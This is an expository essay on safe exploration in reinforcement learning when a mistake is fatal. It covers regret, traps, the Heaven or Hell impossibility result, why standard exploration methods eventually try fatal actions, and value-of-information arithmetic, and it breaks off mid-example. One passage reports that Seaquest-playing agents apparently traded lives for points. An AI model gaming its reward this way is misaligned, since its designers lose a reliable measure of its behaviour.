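# Exploration when a mistake is fatal: risk, prior knowledge and agents with a single life

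## What changes when a mistake ends the agent?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of computer science that studies how an agent can learn to act by trial and error. The agent might be a program that plays a video game or a robot in a warehouse. In the mathematical theory, it is any rule that uses past experience to choose the next action. An agent can learn from an error only if it survives, and most of the theory assumes that it does. The problem of safe exploration arises when that assumption fails, because the agent has to try things in order to learn but does not know which actions would ruin it permanently.

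Leike (2016) describes the standard model in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*. At each time step, the agent takes an action, and the environment (everything outside the agent) returns an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well things are going. The agent's history is the record of these actions, observations and rewards. A policy is a rule that gives the next action, or the probabilities of several actions, for every possible history. The environment determines the probabilities of the next observation and reward, given the history and the agent's action. In a Markov decision process, the kind of environment that theorists study most, the latest observation contains everything relevant to what happens next and is called the state.

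The agent tries to get as much reward as possible over its life. If life has no fixed end, the total may be infinite, so theorists discount later rewards, multiplying a reward $k$ steps away by $\gamma^k$ for some $\gamma$ below 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away keeps about 37 per cent of its value, and the next 459 steps carry 99 per cent of the total weight. The choice of $\gamma$ matters a good deal for irreversible mistakes because most of the lost reward would have come late. Leike remarks that the threat of hell will not deter an agent whose horizon is a single step.

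The agent does not know which environment it is in. A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, the probabilities it gives to the possible environments before it acts. After each step, it multiplies each environment's probability by the probability of what just happened in that environment, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. The updated probabilities are its posterior. A prior includes the truth if it gives the true environment any positive probability. It is correct, which is a much stronger condition, if its probabilities match how often each kind of environment occurs. The Bayes-optimal policy has the highest expected reward under the prior, counting the value of what the agent will learn along the way.

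At every step, the agent can exploit (take the action that looks best so far) or explore (take another action to find out more). *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives a harmless example with two slot machines, one of which pays out two times in three and the other one time in three. An agent that does not know which is which must sometimes pull the worse one, and it loses a third of a reward on average each time it does. Regret is the total reward an agent loses compared with a reference policy, usually the best policy for the true environment. Theorists count a problem as learnable if some algorithm's regret grows more slowly than time, so that the average loss per step shrinks to zero, which is easy to achieve with the slot machines.

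### Resets, ergodicity and bounded losses

It is easy because the agent's actions have no lasting effect on a slot machine. In richer environments, theorists need other guarantees that mistakes will do limited harm, and they have relied on a few of these.

One is the reset, in which the environment returns the agent to the start after each episode of, say, $H$ steps. The agent can lose at most $H$ steps' worth of reward in a bad episode, and it keeps what it has learned for the next one.

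Another assumption is ergodicity, which means that every state can be reached from every other. (Some papers, including *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* (Osband and Van Roy, 2016), reserve the word for environments in which every policy reaches every state, and say "communicating" where some policy does. This section uses the looser sense.) Leike cites a regret bound that relies on this assumption. For an environment with $S$ states and $A$ actions, regret after $t$ steps is at most of order $dS\sqrt{At}$, leaving out logarithmic factors. The factor $d$ is the diameter, roughly the number of steps it takes to get from one state to any other, and so reflects how long a mistake can take to undo. The bound grows more slowly than $t$, as learnability requires. But if there is even one state the agent cannot return from, $d$ is infinite and the bound no longer limits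 regret.

Another assumption is that losses are bounded. Liaw and Plaut (2026) observe in *Learning When Not to Learn* that for slot machines, a limit on how bad a single reward can be is enough by itself. They also show that without this limit, for some distributions of unfamiliar situations, an agent that always acts in the first one it meets has infinite expected regret from that action alone. In an environment with states, limiting each step's loss is not enough, because an agent in a bad state may lose only one unit per step but keep losing it forever. The theory therefore usually assumes resets or ergodicity as well.

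In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) argued that ergodicity is an unrealistic assumption because most physical systems would break before any reasonable amount of exploration had taken place. All theories idealise, but Cohen and colleagues argue convincingly that this idealisation is more dangerous than some others. An algorithm designed for normally distributed noise often does only slightly worse when the noise has another distribution, but an algorithm designed for an ergodic world may fail catastrophically in a real one because its designers assumed that catastrophes could not happen.

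### Traps, death and the single life

A fatal mistake is an action after which the agent can never again do well. A trap is a state, or a set of states, that the agent cannot leave and in which its reward stays low. Death is the extreme case, in which the agent receives no more observations and takes no more actions.

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) defines an agent as dying at a given step if the environment sends back no observation or reward. The agent's policy needs both to choose the next action, so the interaction stops. The paper proves that, for an agent that maximises expected reward, death is equivalent to entering a state that it never leaves and that gives a reward of 0 forever. Therefore, if the designer shifts all rewards to between −1 and 0, death becomes the best available outcome, and an agent that knows its environment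 will seek it. If rewards are between 0 and 1, nothing is worse than death, though a trap that gives a reward of 0 forever is just as bad.

Death and the worst trap therefore have the same effect on the agent's reward, but they differ slightly in what can be learned from them. A robot stuck at the bottom of a shaft with its camera running can still work out that it should not have taken that step, and it can report the mistake if its radio works.

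An agent with a single life gets one episode, with no reset and no later attempt in which to use what it learned. Its world need not contain traps, and much of the work on single lives assumes that it doesn't. In *You Only Live Once*, Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2022) define single-life reinforcement learning with the example of a rescue robot that must fetch something from a collapsed building in one attempt, using experience from before the collapse. Their definition excludes every state that the agent cannot leave, except success, so the robot can get stuck behind rubble but cannot be trapped permanently. *Maximum diffusion reinforcement learning* (2023) offers a guarantee that an agent able to learn a task over many attempts can also learn it in one, but the guarantee depends on ergodicity, which rules out traps.

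Losing the reset hurts learning even in such forgiving worlds. *Ecological Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compared simulated agents that returned to a starting point after each attempt with agents that learned over one very long lifetime. After training on a salad-making task, the agents with resets solved 12 per cent of the test problems and the agents without them solved none. The agents without resets often got stuck in corners of the map or in areas without resources. Later methods have done better at learning in a single lifetime, but they address slow recovery, which is a less serious problem than being unable to recover at all.

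### Who learns from a death

Whether anything can be learned from a death depends on what survives it. We can quantify this with the combination lock, a puzzle that *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) uses for a related purpose. The puzzle is a corridor of $H$ rooms with two doors in each. The good door leads to the next room, the bad door ends the episode, and the only reward lies behind the last good door.

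Suppose first that the agent has many lives and keeps its memory. It learns from each death that a particular door in a particular room is bad, so after at most $H$ deaths (twenty, if there are twenty rooms) it knows the whole corridor. This is the ordinary case of training in a simulator. The agent doesn't really die there, because the learning algorithm keeps receiving observations and treats each "death" as another episode with a poor score.

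If the agent has as many lives as before but carries nothing over between them, its chance of guessing twenty good doors in a row is one in 1,048,576 in every life. The monograph makes the corresponding point about algorithms that do not adapt their exploration between attempts, which need on the order of $2^H$ episodes. The agent's designer might still learn from its deaths by reading the logs and building the next version differently. A population of agents might learn too, if those that got further left more copies of themselves, although no individual would have learned anything about the doors that killed it.

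With only one life, the chance is one in 1,048,576. If the agent picks a bad door, it cannot use the lesson. An onlooker may learn which door was bad, but by definition there is no later attempt in which to apply that knowledge.

An agent that trains in simulation can make fatal mistakes and start again. Kosoy (2019) notes in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* that this stops working when the simulation does not reproduce all the intricacies of the physical world, and gives spacecraft and surgery as examples. The agent will then face the dangers that the simulator leaves out for the first time in its one real life.

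### Heaven or Hell

The combination lock is hard for an agent with one life because it requires twenty lucky guesses, but the subject's central impossibility result uses an example that requires only one. That example goes back at least to Marcus Hutter's 2005 work, and *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls it the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

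The agent starts in a state with two actions, left and right, and can't tell where each one leads. In one environment, left leads to Hell, where the reward is 0 at every step, and right leads to Heaven, where it is 1 at every step. In the other environment, the two are swapped. The agent can never leave Heaven or Hell once it arrives. It lives for $T$ steps and, for simplicity, collects its first reward on arrival. Its regret relative to a policy that knows the way to Heaven is as follows.

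| Policy | Regret if left is fatal | Regret if right is fatal |
|---|---|---|
| Go left | $T$ | 0 |
| Go right | 0 | $T$ |
| Go left with probability $p$ | $pT$ | $(1-p)T$ |

The last row covers every possible algorithm. Before its first action, the agent has seen the same thing in both environments, so it must go left with the same probability $p$ in both. Nothing it does after that action affects its reward. The two expected regrets therefore add up to $T$, so at least one is $T/2$ or more. Regret grows in proportion to time, and the problem is not learnable.

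A cautious designer might ask for the minimax policy, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines as the one that minimises the maximum regret over a class of environments. Here, that policy amounts to tossing a coin to choose between the two actions. Osband and Van Roy show that even if the agent knows the entire structure of the problem except which action is the good one, no algorithm has an expected regret below $T/2$ when both are equally likely.

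A Bayesian agent's posterior still equals its prior when it chooses, because only the consequence of the choice would provide evidence to change it. If the prior gives a 99 per cent probability that right leads to Heaven, the Bayes-optimal agent goes right and expects to lose $T/100$. If the prior is correct, that is much better than $T/2$, but it is still proportional to $T$. In the environment where right is fatal, the agent loses everything.

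The safety nets show how much of the difficulty comes from having no way out of Hell. If Hell has a door back to the start, an agent that guesses wrong loses one step in Hell and one on the way out, so its total regret is 2 however long it lives. If Hell stays closed but the agent is reset every $H$ steps and keeps its memory, it loses at most $H$ in total, because it makes the mistake only once.

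In Kosoy's version of the example, the agent cannot play safe by doing nothing. It starts in a good state and receives full reward as long as it takes action $a$, while action $b$ drops it into a trap. In the twin environment, the roles of $a$ and $b$ are exchanged. The agent must therefore take the right action to stay where it is, and it cannot tell which action that is without knowing which environment it is in.

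A more serious objection is that real dangers usually give some warning, as a cliff does by looking steep. The argument accepts this. It rules out only an algorithm with a guarantee for every environment in a class that contains both twins. An agent whose environments come with reliable warnings faces a smaller class, but somebody must already have known that the warnings are reliable.

An agent can also ignore warnings that are available to it. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) constructs two environments for planners that use only the average prediction of a learned world model. In both, a crossing can reach the goal in $T$ blocks of actions, but in one of them it ends, with probability $p$, in a state the agent can't leave. The average prediction is the same in both, so the planner behaves the same way in both, and its losses across the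 two add up to at least $p(L-T)/2$ blocks, rounded down, where $L$ is the length of the episode. With $L = 100$, $T = 20$ and $p = 1/4$, that is ten blocks. Unlike in Heaven or Hell, the agent can avoid this loss by planning differently. Under some further assumptions, the paper's own planner, which doesn't rely on the average alone, loses nothing in either environment.

### Where to start counting

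All of the regrets above count from the start of the agent's life. Many optimistic-sounding theorems depend on a different measure, which compares the agent at each step with the best policy starting from the agent's current state and counts only the shortfall as regret.

If an agent with a lifetime of a thousand steps goes to Hell, Plaut and colleagues give it a regret of $T-1$, or 999, counted from the start (they treat the first step as common to both paths). Counted from where it stands, its regret in Hell is zero, because every action there is equally good. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent in a trap as "(finally) acting optimally". By the same accounting, a chess player who loses the queen on move five and then defends the lost position perfectly would be judged to have played almost perfectly.

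Plaut and colleagues split regret into two parts, which helps explain the missing 999. The split uses two totals for the reference policy. The first is the reward it collects when it acts from the start. The second is the sum of the rewards for the actions it would take in each state the agent actually visited. The first total minus the second measures how much worse the agent's states were, and the second minus the agent's own reward measures how much worse its actions were in those states. Full regret is the sum of these two differences. Regret measured from the agent's current state includes only the second difference, so it misses the loss in Hell, which comes entirely from the first.

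People use the laxer standard partly because it can be met, whereas Heaven or Hell makes the stricter one unattainable without further assumptions. Asymptotic optimality, the best-known goal for agents in general environments, is a standard of the laxer kind. It measures whether the agent has stopped making mistakes that it could still avoid. The choice of standard matters less in a world without traps. Leike proved that if the environment always lets the agent recover most of what it has lost, and the discounting is reasonably well behaved, then an agent that does well by the laxer standard also has regret from the start of life that grows more slowly than time. When a mistake is fatal, an agent can meet the laxer standard and still fail the stricter one.

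### Ways out

Since no algorithm can solve Heaven or Hell as it stands, every positive result has to add something to the problem. The most common addition is the assumption that all mistakes are repairable, through resets or ergodicity. A designer can instead give the agent knowledge beforehand, such as a good prior or a list of forbidden actions. Another option is a safe fallback, a default action known to be harmless, though taking the default teaches the agent nothing about the risky action. The designer can also let the agent ask a mentor, a person or trusted system that already knows which action to take.

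## Why do standard exploration methods lead to a fatal mistake?

Theorists developed most exploration methods for slot machines, or for environments with resets or ergodicity, where a bad action only loses some reward. Plaut and colleagues observe that nearly all learning algorithms with proven regret bounds essentially rely on trying every possible behaviour. If one of those behaviours is fatal, such an algorithm will eventually try it. The methods differ in how they choose what to try, so they also differ in how soon they make the fatal mistake.

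One example can illustrate the problem for all the standard methods. At every step, an agent chooses among four actions. It knows that three are safe and that each gives a reward of 0.9. The fourth opens a door that the agent has never been through. Its prior assigns a 1 per cent probability that the door leads to Heaven (reward 1 forever) and a 99 per cent probability that it leads to Hell (reward 0 forever). The door actually leads to Hell. A Bayes-optimal agent leaves it shut, because opening it gives an expected reward of 0.01 per step, while a safe action gives 0.9.

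### Random actions

The simplest method is epsilon-greedy exploration. With probability $1-\varepsilon$ the agent takes the action that looks best so far, and with probability $\varepsilon$ it picks an action at random. If $\varepsilon$ is 1 per cent, the agent opens the door with probability $0.01 \times 1/4$, or 0.25 per cent, at each step. Its chance of surviving $t$ steps is $0.9975^t$, which falls to one half after about 277 steps and to 8 per cent after a thousand. A robot that acted once a second would have a median life of less than five minutes.

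The random draw does not depend on anything the agent has learned, so the agent would open the door just as often even if it were certain that Hell was behind it.

Exploring less as time goes on can delay the agent's death without preventing it. If $\varepsilon$ is $1/t$ at step $t$, the agent still takes infinitely many random actions in an endless life and still dies with probability 1. Its chance of survival halves each time its life gets sixteen times longer. If $\varepsilon$ falls faster, as $1/t^2$, the agent has a 64 per cent chance (exactly $2/\pi$) of never opening the door. But it then takes only about 1.6 random actions on average in its entire life, including one at the first step, and it can hardly learn much from those. Even the $1/t$ schedule may explore too little because, as Cohen and colleagues point out, an agent using it can miss features of its environment that become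 visible only at ever rarer moments.

### Optimism and sampling

Instead of exploring at random, an optimistic agent assumes the best about whatever it doesn't know. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) gives a very general version of this method. The agent starts with a finite list of possible environments, picks the one that offers the highest reward, and follows the best policy for it. When an observation contradicts that environment, the agent removes it from the list and picks again.

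This agent opens the door at its first step because a reward of 1 is higher than a reward of 0.9. The 1 per cent doesn't affect the decision, because the algorithm has no prior, only a list of environments that experience has not yet ruled out. It would still open the door at its first step if a million of them had Hell behind it and one had Heaven. The agent rules out Heaven one step later, after it has already opened the door.

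Thompson sampling, or posterior sampling, does use the probabilities. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) analyses a version in which the agent draws one environment at random from its posterior and acts as if it were the true one. The agent does this for one effective horizon, the number of steps that carries nearly all of the discounted weight, and then draws again. In the example, it draws Heaven one time in a hundred. The agent learns nothing about the door while it stays shut, so the probability never falls, and after 69 draws half of such agents have gone through.

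Leike and colleagues describe a harmless problem with much the same structure. An agent faces one of $n$ possible slot machines, each with $n+1$ arms. On every machine, arm 1 pays slightly less than 1, one other arm pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. The arm that pays 1 is different on each machine. If arm 1 pays close enough to 1, the Bayes-optimal policy is to stay with it, whereas Thompson sampling tries $n/2$ arms on average before it finds the best one. If the arms that pay nothing were fatal, and there were a hundred equally likely machines, an agent using Thompson sampling would have a 99 per cent chance of dying on its first try, for a tiny improvement over arm 1.

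*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) measured this risk in a milder setting, a simulated slot machine with two arms. In 99 per cent of the simulated worlds, the arm that paid out more often could also give a reward of −1000. With a correct prior, a Bayesian agent that always took the action with the highest expected reward suffered this catastrophe in 4.0 per cent of runs, and an agent using Thompson sampling in 7.5 per cent. With a prior that gave dangerous worlds a probability of only 1 per cent, the rates were 65.0 and 64.5 per cent. Sampling therefore nearly doubled the risk when the agent's beliefs were right and made almost no difference when they were badly wrong. The catastrophe was a heavy loss and not a death, so the agents could keep playing and learn from it.

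### Seeking information

Another family of methods puts a value on information itself. The usual measure is information gain, which is how far an observation shifts the agent's beliefs:

$$\sum_\nu w(\nu \mid h')\,\log\frac{w(\nu \mid h')}{w(\nu \mid h)}$$

Here $w(\nu \mid h)$ is the probability that the agent gives to environment $\nu$ after the history $h$, and $h'$ is the history with the new observations added. In the example, going through the door settles the only open question, so the expected gain equals the agent's whole uncertainty, about 0.08 bits. If Heaven and Hell were equally likely, the expected gain would be one bit, the most that any yes-or-no question can yield, and the agent would gain that bit whether it found Heaven or Hell.

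Tor Lattimore's BayesExp agent normally follows the Bayes-optimal policy. *AIXIjs* (2017), which presents a software demonstration of such agents, describes when BayesExp explores instead. At every step, the agent calculates how much information it could expect to gain from a policy that sought only information. When that amount exceeds a threshold, the agent follows the information-seeking policy for an entire effective horizon. The threshold shrinks towards zero over time, while the expected gain from opening the door stays at 0.08 bits while the door is shut. The threshold must therefore eventually fall below 0.08 bits, and the agent then goes through the door without ever comparing the information with the reward it could lose.

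Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, replaced the threshold with a probability. Their agent, Inq (for "inquisitive"), considers exploratory expeditions of every length. At each step it follows a given expedition of $m$ steps with a probability proportional to the expected information gain, up to a maximum of $1/(m^2(m+1))$, and it decides again at the next step whether to continue. If the constant of proportionality is 1, the one-step expedition through the door has, by itself, a probability of 8 per cent at every step, so at least half of all such agents will go through within nine steps.

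Information-seeking agents are in one respect more reckless than Thompson sampling. Leike and colleagues call Thompson sampling's exploration more reward-oriented. Suppose the agent knows there is a Hell behind the door but not whether its walls are red or green. Thompson sampling never opens the door, because opening it is a bad choice in every environment the agent could sample. BayesExp, an information-seeking agent, opens it to find out the colour.

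### The guarantee behind the exploration

The designers of BayesExp and Inq accepted so much exploration because it bought a guarantee, asymptotic optimality. Write $V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t})$ for the value of policy $\pi$ in environment $\mu$ after the history before step $t$, meaning the discounted reward that the agent can expect from then on, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Write $V^*_\mu(h_{<t})$ for the highest value that any policy could have from the same point. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, defined two versions of the guarantee, given here in the form for environments that involve chance. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of a class,

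$$V^*_\mu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad \text{with probability 1.}$$

An agent is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this shortfall over all steps so far goes to zero with probability 1. It can make infinitely many bad mistakes, as long as the share of its time they take up goes to zero. With two slot machines, a strongly optimal agent's probability of choosing the better one must approach 1, while a weakly optimal agent only needs the share of its choices that go to the better one to approach 1.

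Strong optimality is hard to achieve in the class of all computable environments, meaning those a computer program could simulate. Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy achieves it when the discounting is computable. Their argument uses a world with two actions, *up*, which gives a reward of 1/2, and *down*, which gives none. A strongly optimal policy must eventually stop making long runs of *down*, or its value would keep dropping below 1/2. But another computable world behaves the same way up to that point, and then a long enough run of *down* unlocks a reward of 1 forever. The policy never makes such a run, so it keeps getting 1/2 when it could have had a value of at least 3/4. Inq avoids this problem by exploring at random. Its probability of exploring goes to zero, but it never stops exploring for good. Inq is strongly optimal if its horizon does not keep growing.

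### Trying everything

In 2020, Cohen and colleagues worked out what this endless exploration means for an agent that can die. They assume that the true environment contains no Heaven, meaning that no course of action has a value that approaches 1. Such a value would mean near-maximal reward forever. The agent may still receive the maximal reward infinitely often, as long as it does not do so nearly all the time.

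Under this assumption they prove what they call the "Try Everything" lemma. It applies to any situation that recurs infinitely often and that a program could recognise from the agent's history. For any plan that a program could carry out and any number of steps $m$, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, follow that plan for $m$ steps from that situation infinitely many times.

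The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that in some recurring situation the agent takes a certain action five times and then never again. Consider a second environment that is identical to the true one until the agent takes this action a sixth time, and then gives maximal reward forever. This environment is computable, so the guarantee applies to it. Since the agent never takes the action a sixth time, its history is the same in both environments. In the second, however, a sixth try would earn maximal reward forever each time the situation recurs, while the agent's value stays below 1 by some fixed margin. The agent therefore falls short of the optimum infinitely often, which a strongly optimal agent cannot do. The same argument works for any number of tries, and induction extends it from single actions to plans of any length.

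An event is accessible if there is a recurring situation from which some plan would cause it with probability at least $\varepsilon$, for a fixed $\varepsilon$ above zero. By the lemma, the agent carries out that plan repeatedly. The probability that the event has still not happened after $N$ separate tries is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^N$, which goes to zero. For example, if each try has a one in a thousand chance of causing the event, the agent has less than a 1 per cent chance of getting through five thousand tries without it. This proves the main theorem, that every event, including the agent's own destruction, either happens or becomes inaccessible. The result is slightly weaker for weakly optimal agents, since it covers only opportunities that recur in a positive fraction of all steps.

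Leike and colleagues had remarked four years earlier that this kind of optimality forces an agent into every trap, in case there is treasure inside. One co-author of the 2020 paper recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out for the rest of his life. An agent with the optimality guarantee would have to jump, and do so again if it survived.

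### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem concerns an endless life and sets no time limit, so it is compatible with an agent that survives for a billion years before it tries the fatal action. Leike explains that no rate of convergence can be guaranteed in environments as general as these, though narrower classes do allow rates. Sunehag and Hutter prove that their optimistic agent falls short of the best available value by more than a chosen tolerance on only a limited number of steps. For a list of a hundred environments, $\gamma = 0.99$ and a tolerance of one per cent of the maximum, the limit is about 46,000 steps. But the bound compares the agent's value with the best still available from its current position, so an agent that opened the door at step one easily satisfies it. Evidence that death comes soon has to come from worked examples like the one above or from simulations. In a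 gridworld with traps run by Cohen and colleagues, for example, Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling explored until they fell in.

It is also unclear whether the theorem applies to Thompson sampling. Cohen and colleagues count it as weakly optimal, citing Leike and colleagues, who proved a different property (the expected shortfall goes to zero) and left weak optimality open. Cohen and colleagues also state that all three agents satisfy the lemma anyway, even in environments that contain a Heaven. This is plausible for Thompson sampling, because an environment in which one more try leads to Heaven keeps some posterior probability until the agent makes that try.

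A more serious limitation is that the proof requires a guarantee over all computable environments. These include far-fetched worlds, such as one where the sixth jump from a roof leads to eternal bliss, and the proof fails without them. A sensible designer would willingly give up the guarantee in such worlds. Hardly any real program could offer the full guarantee anyway. Lattimore and Hutter proved that no computable deterministic policy is even weakly optimal in all deterministic computable environments, though their result doesn't cover programs that use randomness.

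I don't think this solves the problem, because the argument needs only one such world for each dangerous action, and ruling them all out requires already knowing which actions are not worth trying. Endless exploration also occurs outside exotic environments. *Logarithmic Regret of Exploration in Average Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2025) contains a similar result for ordinary Markov decision processes. Suppose there is an alternative environment that looks the same to an agent that behaves optimally, but in which a different policy would be better. Then any algorithm whose average regret goes to zero and that does not change its policy too often will return to exploration infinitely many times with probability 1.

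Cohen and colleagues call an agent "incapacitated" when its destruction has become inaccessible. The theorem itself does not involve capacity, and it holds for every event, including welcome ones. They acknowledge that nobody would call a chess program incapacitated because no sequence of moves can destroy it. They use the word because an agent in the physical world can hardly lose every means of destroying itself without losing a great deal else. Their example is psychiatric hospitals, where the staff know that even a pen gives a patient the capacity for self-destruction. This seems right for a robot or an autopilot, though it is a judgement about the world and not part of the proof. The condition is also a strong one. An agent that stands near a cliff and sensibly never jumps does not meet it, because the agent still could jump.

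A designer might want an agent to be sure of eventually doing as well as possible, and also to stay alive. These goals still conflict if the environment might hide a reward behind a danger, because the agent can be sure of eventually doing as well as possible there only if it keeps testing the danger. To stay alive, it has to leave some questions unanswered, as a Bayes-optimal agent does when it stops exploring.

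### Agents that can die many times

An agent with many lives can often learn from its mistakes, but it may still repeat them. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) studied deep Q-networks, then a leading method for playing video games. A deep Q-network is a neural network that estimates the total future reward of each action and trains on a stored sample of the agent's experience. The paper found that these agents kept repeating catastrophic errors that they had already learned to avoid.

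The simplest test by Lipton and colleagues was a game in which a player walks along a hill that slopes upward to the right. The reward at each step is the player's height, and a player who goes too far to the right falls off. To do well, the player only has to move left above a certain point and right below it. The network quickly learned a good policy, but with more training it drifted into always moving right, and the player fell again. Once the agent stopped falling, falls made up less and less of its training data, and the network forgot them. Lipton and colleagues compare such an agent to a self-driving car that has to hit a few pedestrians from time to time to remember that it shouldn't. A larger penalty for falling does not prevent the forgetting, because the penalty disappears from the data along with the falls.

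Their remedy, which they call intrinsic fear, adds a second network that learns to predict the probability $F(s)$ that state $s$ will lead to a catastrophe within a set number of steps. To train it, the algorithm stores the last few states before each catastrophe in a separate "danger buffer" and never discards them. The algorithm then subtracts a penalty, $\lambda F(s)$, from the value that the first network learns for moving into state $s$.

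On the hill, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs. In a second task, balancing a pole on a cart, the warning had to cover the twenty steps before a fall instead of five, because by five steps before, it is too late to save the pole. Lipton and colleagues report more reward in all three video games they tried, but in Seaquest, a submarine game, the agents lost lives about as often as before. The researchers suspect that these agents had found a way to trade lives for points.

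Ten years later, *Learning From Failures* (Miao, 2026) applied the same idea to robotics. Its method stores the last steps of every training episode that ends in a fall or a collision. At each new step, the robot's controller proposes several actions, usually five or ten. The method finds past failures that began in similar states, scores each proposal by its predicted risk and its distance from what the robot did then, and picks the one with the best score. This improved sample efficiency by an average of 33 per cent across three learning algorithms and four simulated tasks. In one early phase of training, simulated humanoids stayed up for an average of 829 steps out of a possible 1,000, compared with 431 without it. Miao also applied the method to a real two-legged robot that had to climb stairs.

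Both methods reduce the number of deaths after the first, which is very useful if the agent can start again but doesn't help an agent with a single life. The fear network needs examples of states that led to catastrophe, and there are none until a catastrophe happens. If the agent facing the door had a danger buffer, for example, it would add the first entry only on arriving in Hell. Miao's memory needs even more examples, because the algorithm updates it only after a batch of new failures, typically between 100 and 300.

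## When is information worth the risk of dying?

An agent with a single life has to decide before acting whether what it might learn from an action is worth the chance that the action kills it. A Bayes-optimal agent needs no separate rule for exploring, because its expected reward already includes the value of what it will learn. To work out that value, the agent must predict how its beliefs will change, usually by treating them as part of the state.

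### Beliefs as part of the state

Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, set out this construction, the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process. Its states, or "hyper-states", have two parts: the ordinary state $s$ and a set of counts $\phi$ that sums up the agent's beliefs. The counts record how often each action in each state has led to each next state, and they start from a few imaginary observations that stand for the prior. If an action has a count of 3 for one outcome and 1 for another, the agent gives the first outcome a probability of 3/4. Every real step adds one to the matching count. The highest expected reward from a hyper-state is then

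$$V^*(s,\phi)=\max_a\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,\phi,a)\,V^*(s',\phi')\Big]$$

Here $R(s,a)$ is the immediate reward, $P(s'\mid s,\phi,a)$ is the probability of the next state $s'$ based on the counts, and $\phi'$ is the set of counts after the move. The equation contains no unknown quantities, because the agent's uncertainty about the world is now a known part of the state. In principle, the agent can therefore solve the whole problem by planning before it takes its first step.

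What the agent learns affects its reward only through $\phi'$, because better beliefs allow better choices from the next step on. The value of a piece of information is the expected reward of the best plan that can use it, minus that of the best plan that can't. The information has no value if the agent would do the same thing whatever it found out.

If $s'$ is death and rewards lie between 0 and 1, then $V^*(s',\phi')$ is 0 whatever the counts in $\phi'$, even if the agent's beliefs are perfect. So information has value only in the futures where the agent survives to use it.

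### A harmless test and a fatal one

A small example shows how much this matters. A safe action pays 0.5 at every step forever. An untried action pays 1 at every step forever with probability 0.8, and kills the agent at once with probability 0.2. If we scale values so that a reward of 1 forever is worth 1, the safe action is worth 0.5 and the untried one 0.8. An agent that maximises expected reward, and has no other options, will therefore try the new action and accept one chance in five of dying. (Whether it ought to be more averse to risk than that is a separate question.)

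Suppose the agent can also run a harmless test that takes $c$ steps, yields no reward while it runs, and shows for certain whether the new action is fatal. The agent then takes the new action if it is safe and otherwise stays with the old one. Before accounting for the delay, this plan is worth $0.8\times1+0.2\times0.5=0.9$. The delay reduces this to $0.9\gamma^c$, so testing is better than simply trying the action as long as $0.9\gamma^c$ exceeds 0.8. The test can therefore take up to 11 steps at a discount factor of 0.99, and up to 117 at 0.999.

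Trying the action and running the test both reveal for certain whether the action is fatal, so both have an expected information gain of 0.72 bits. But the agent that tries the action gets an expected 0.8, the same as if it took the action and learned nothing. The test's advantage of 0.1, before accounting for the delay, comes entirely from cases where the action is fatal and the agent, having learned this from the test, survives to collect 0.5.

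If a failed attempt lost the agent only one step's reward, trying would capture nearly all of that advantage. The agent could then return to the safe action, so at a discount factor of 0.99 the attempt would be worth $0.8+0.2\times0.99\times0.5$, or 0.899. The difference is larger for unpromising actions. The new action is worth trying if its chance of success is above about 1 per cent when failure loses a single step, but the chance must be above 50 per cent when failure kills. As the discount factor approaches 1, the first threshold falls towards zero because the later rewards from a discovery count for more, while the second stays at 50 per cent.

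The same arithmetic applies to the door in the previous section, which leads to Heaven with a probability of 1 per cent, while the safe actions give a reward of 0.9. Finding out for certain where the door leads, without going through it, would provide the same 0.08 bits that led the information-seeking agents to enter, but would raise the agent's expected reward only from 0.9 to 0.901. Looking is worthwhile if the agent loses no reward by doing so, but at a discount factor of 0.99 the gain is too small to justify giving up even one step's reward.

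Sometimes an agent can learn whether an action is fatal by waiting, without running a test. Suppose it can go on collecting 0.5 until it finds out whether the new action is fatal. Waiting is then worth $0.5+0.4\gamma^c$, and at a discount factor of 0.99 it beats acting at once if the information arrives within 28 steps. An agent that compared only "now" with "never" would act immediately, since 0.8 is more than 0.5. Economists have known about this effect since 1974, when Arrow and Fisher, and separately Henry, studied irreversible decisions with uncertain consequences. In *Acting in the Darkness*, Guillouet and Martimort (2026) summarise this work as showing that a decision maker in this position should value waiting because it preserves flexibility. They add that this literature treats information as arriving from outside, whereas in many environmental problems it depends on what the decision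 maker does. An exploring agent's information also usually depends on its own actions, which can make waiting useless.

### A cliff in the dark

An agent chooses a position between 0 and 1 at each step. A fixed threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in that range. If the agent goes past the threshold, it dies and gets nothing. Otherwise, its reward for the step equals its position. Johari and Schmit (2018), in *Learning with Abandonment*, analyse this problem for a company that decides how many e-mails to send to a customer. Sending more e-mails benefits the company up to a point, beyond which the customer unsubscribes for good.

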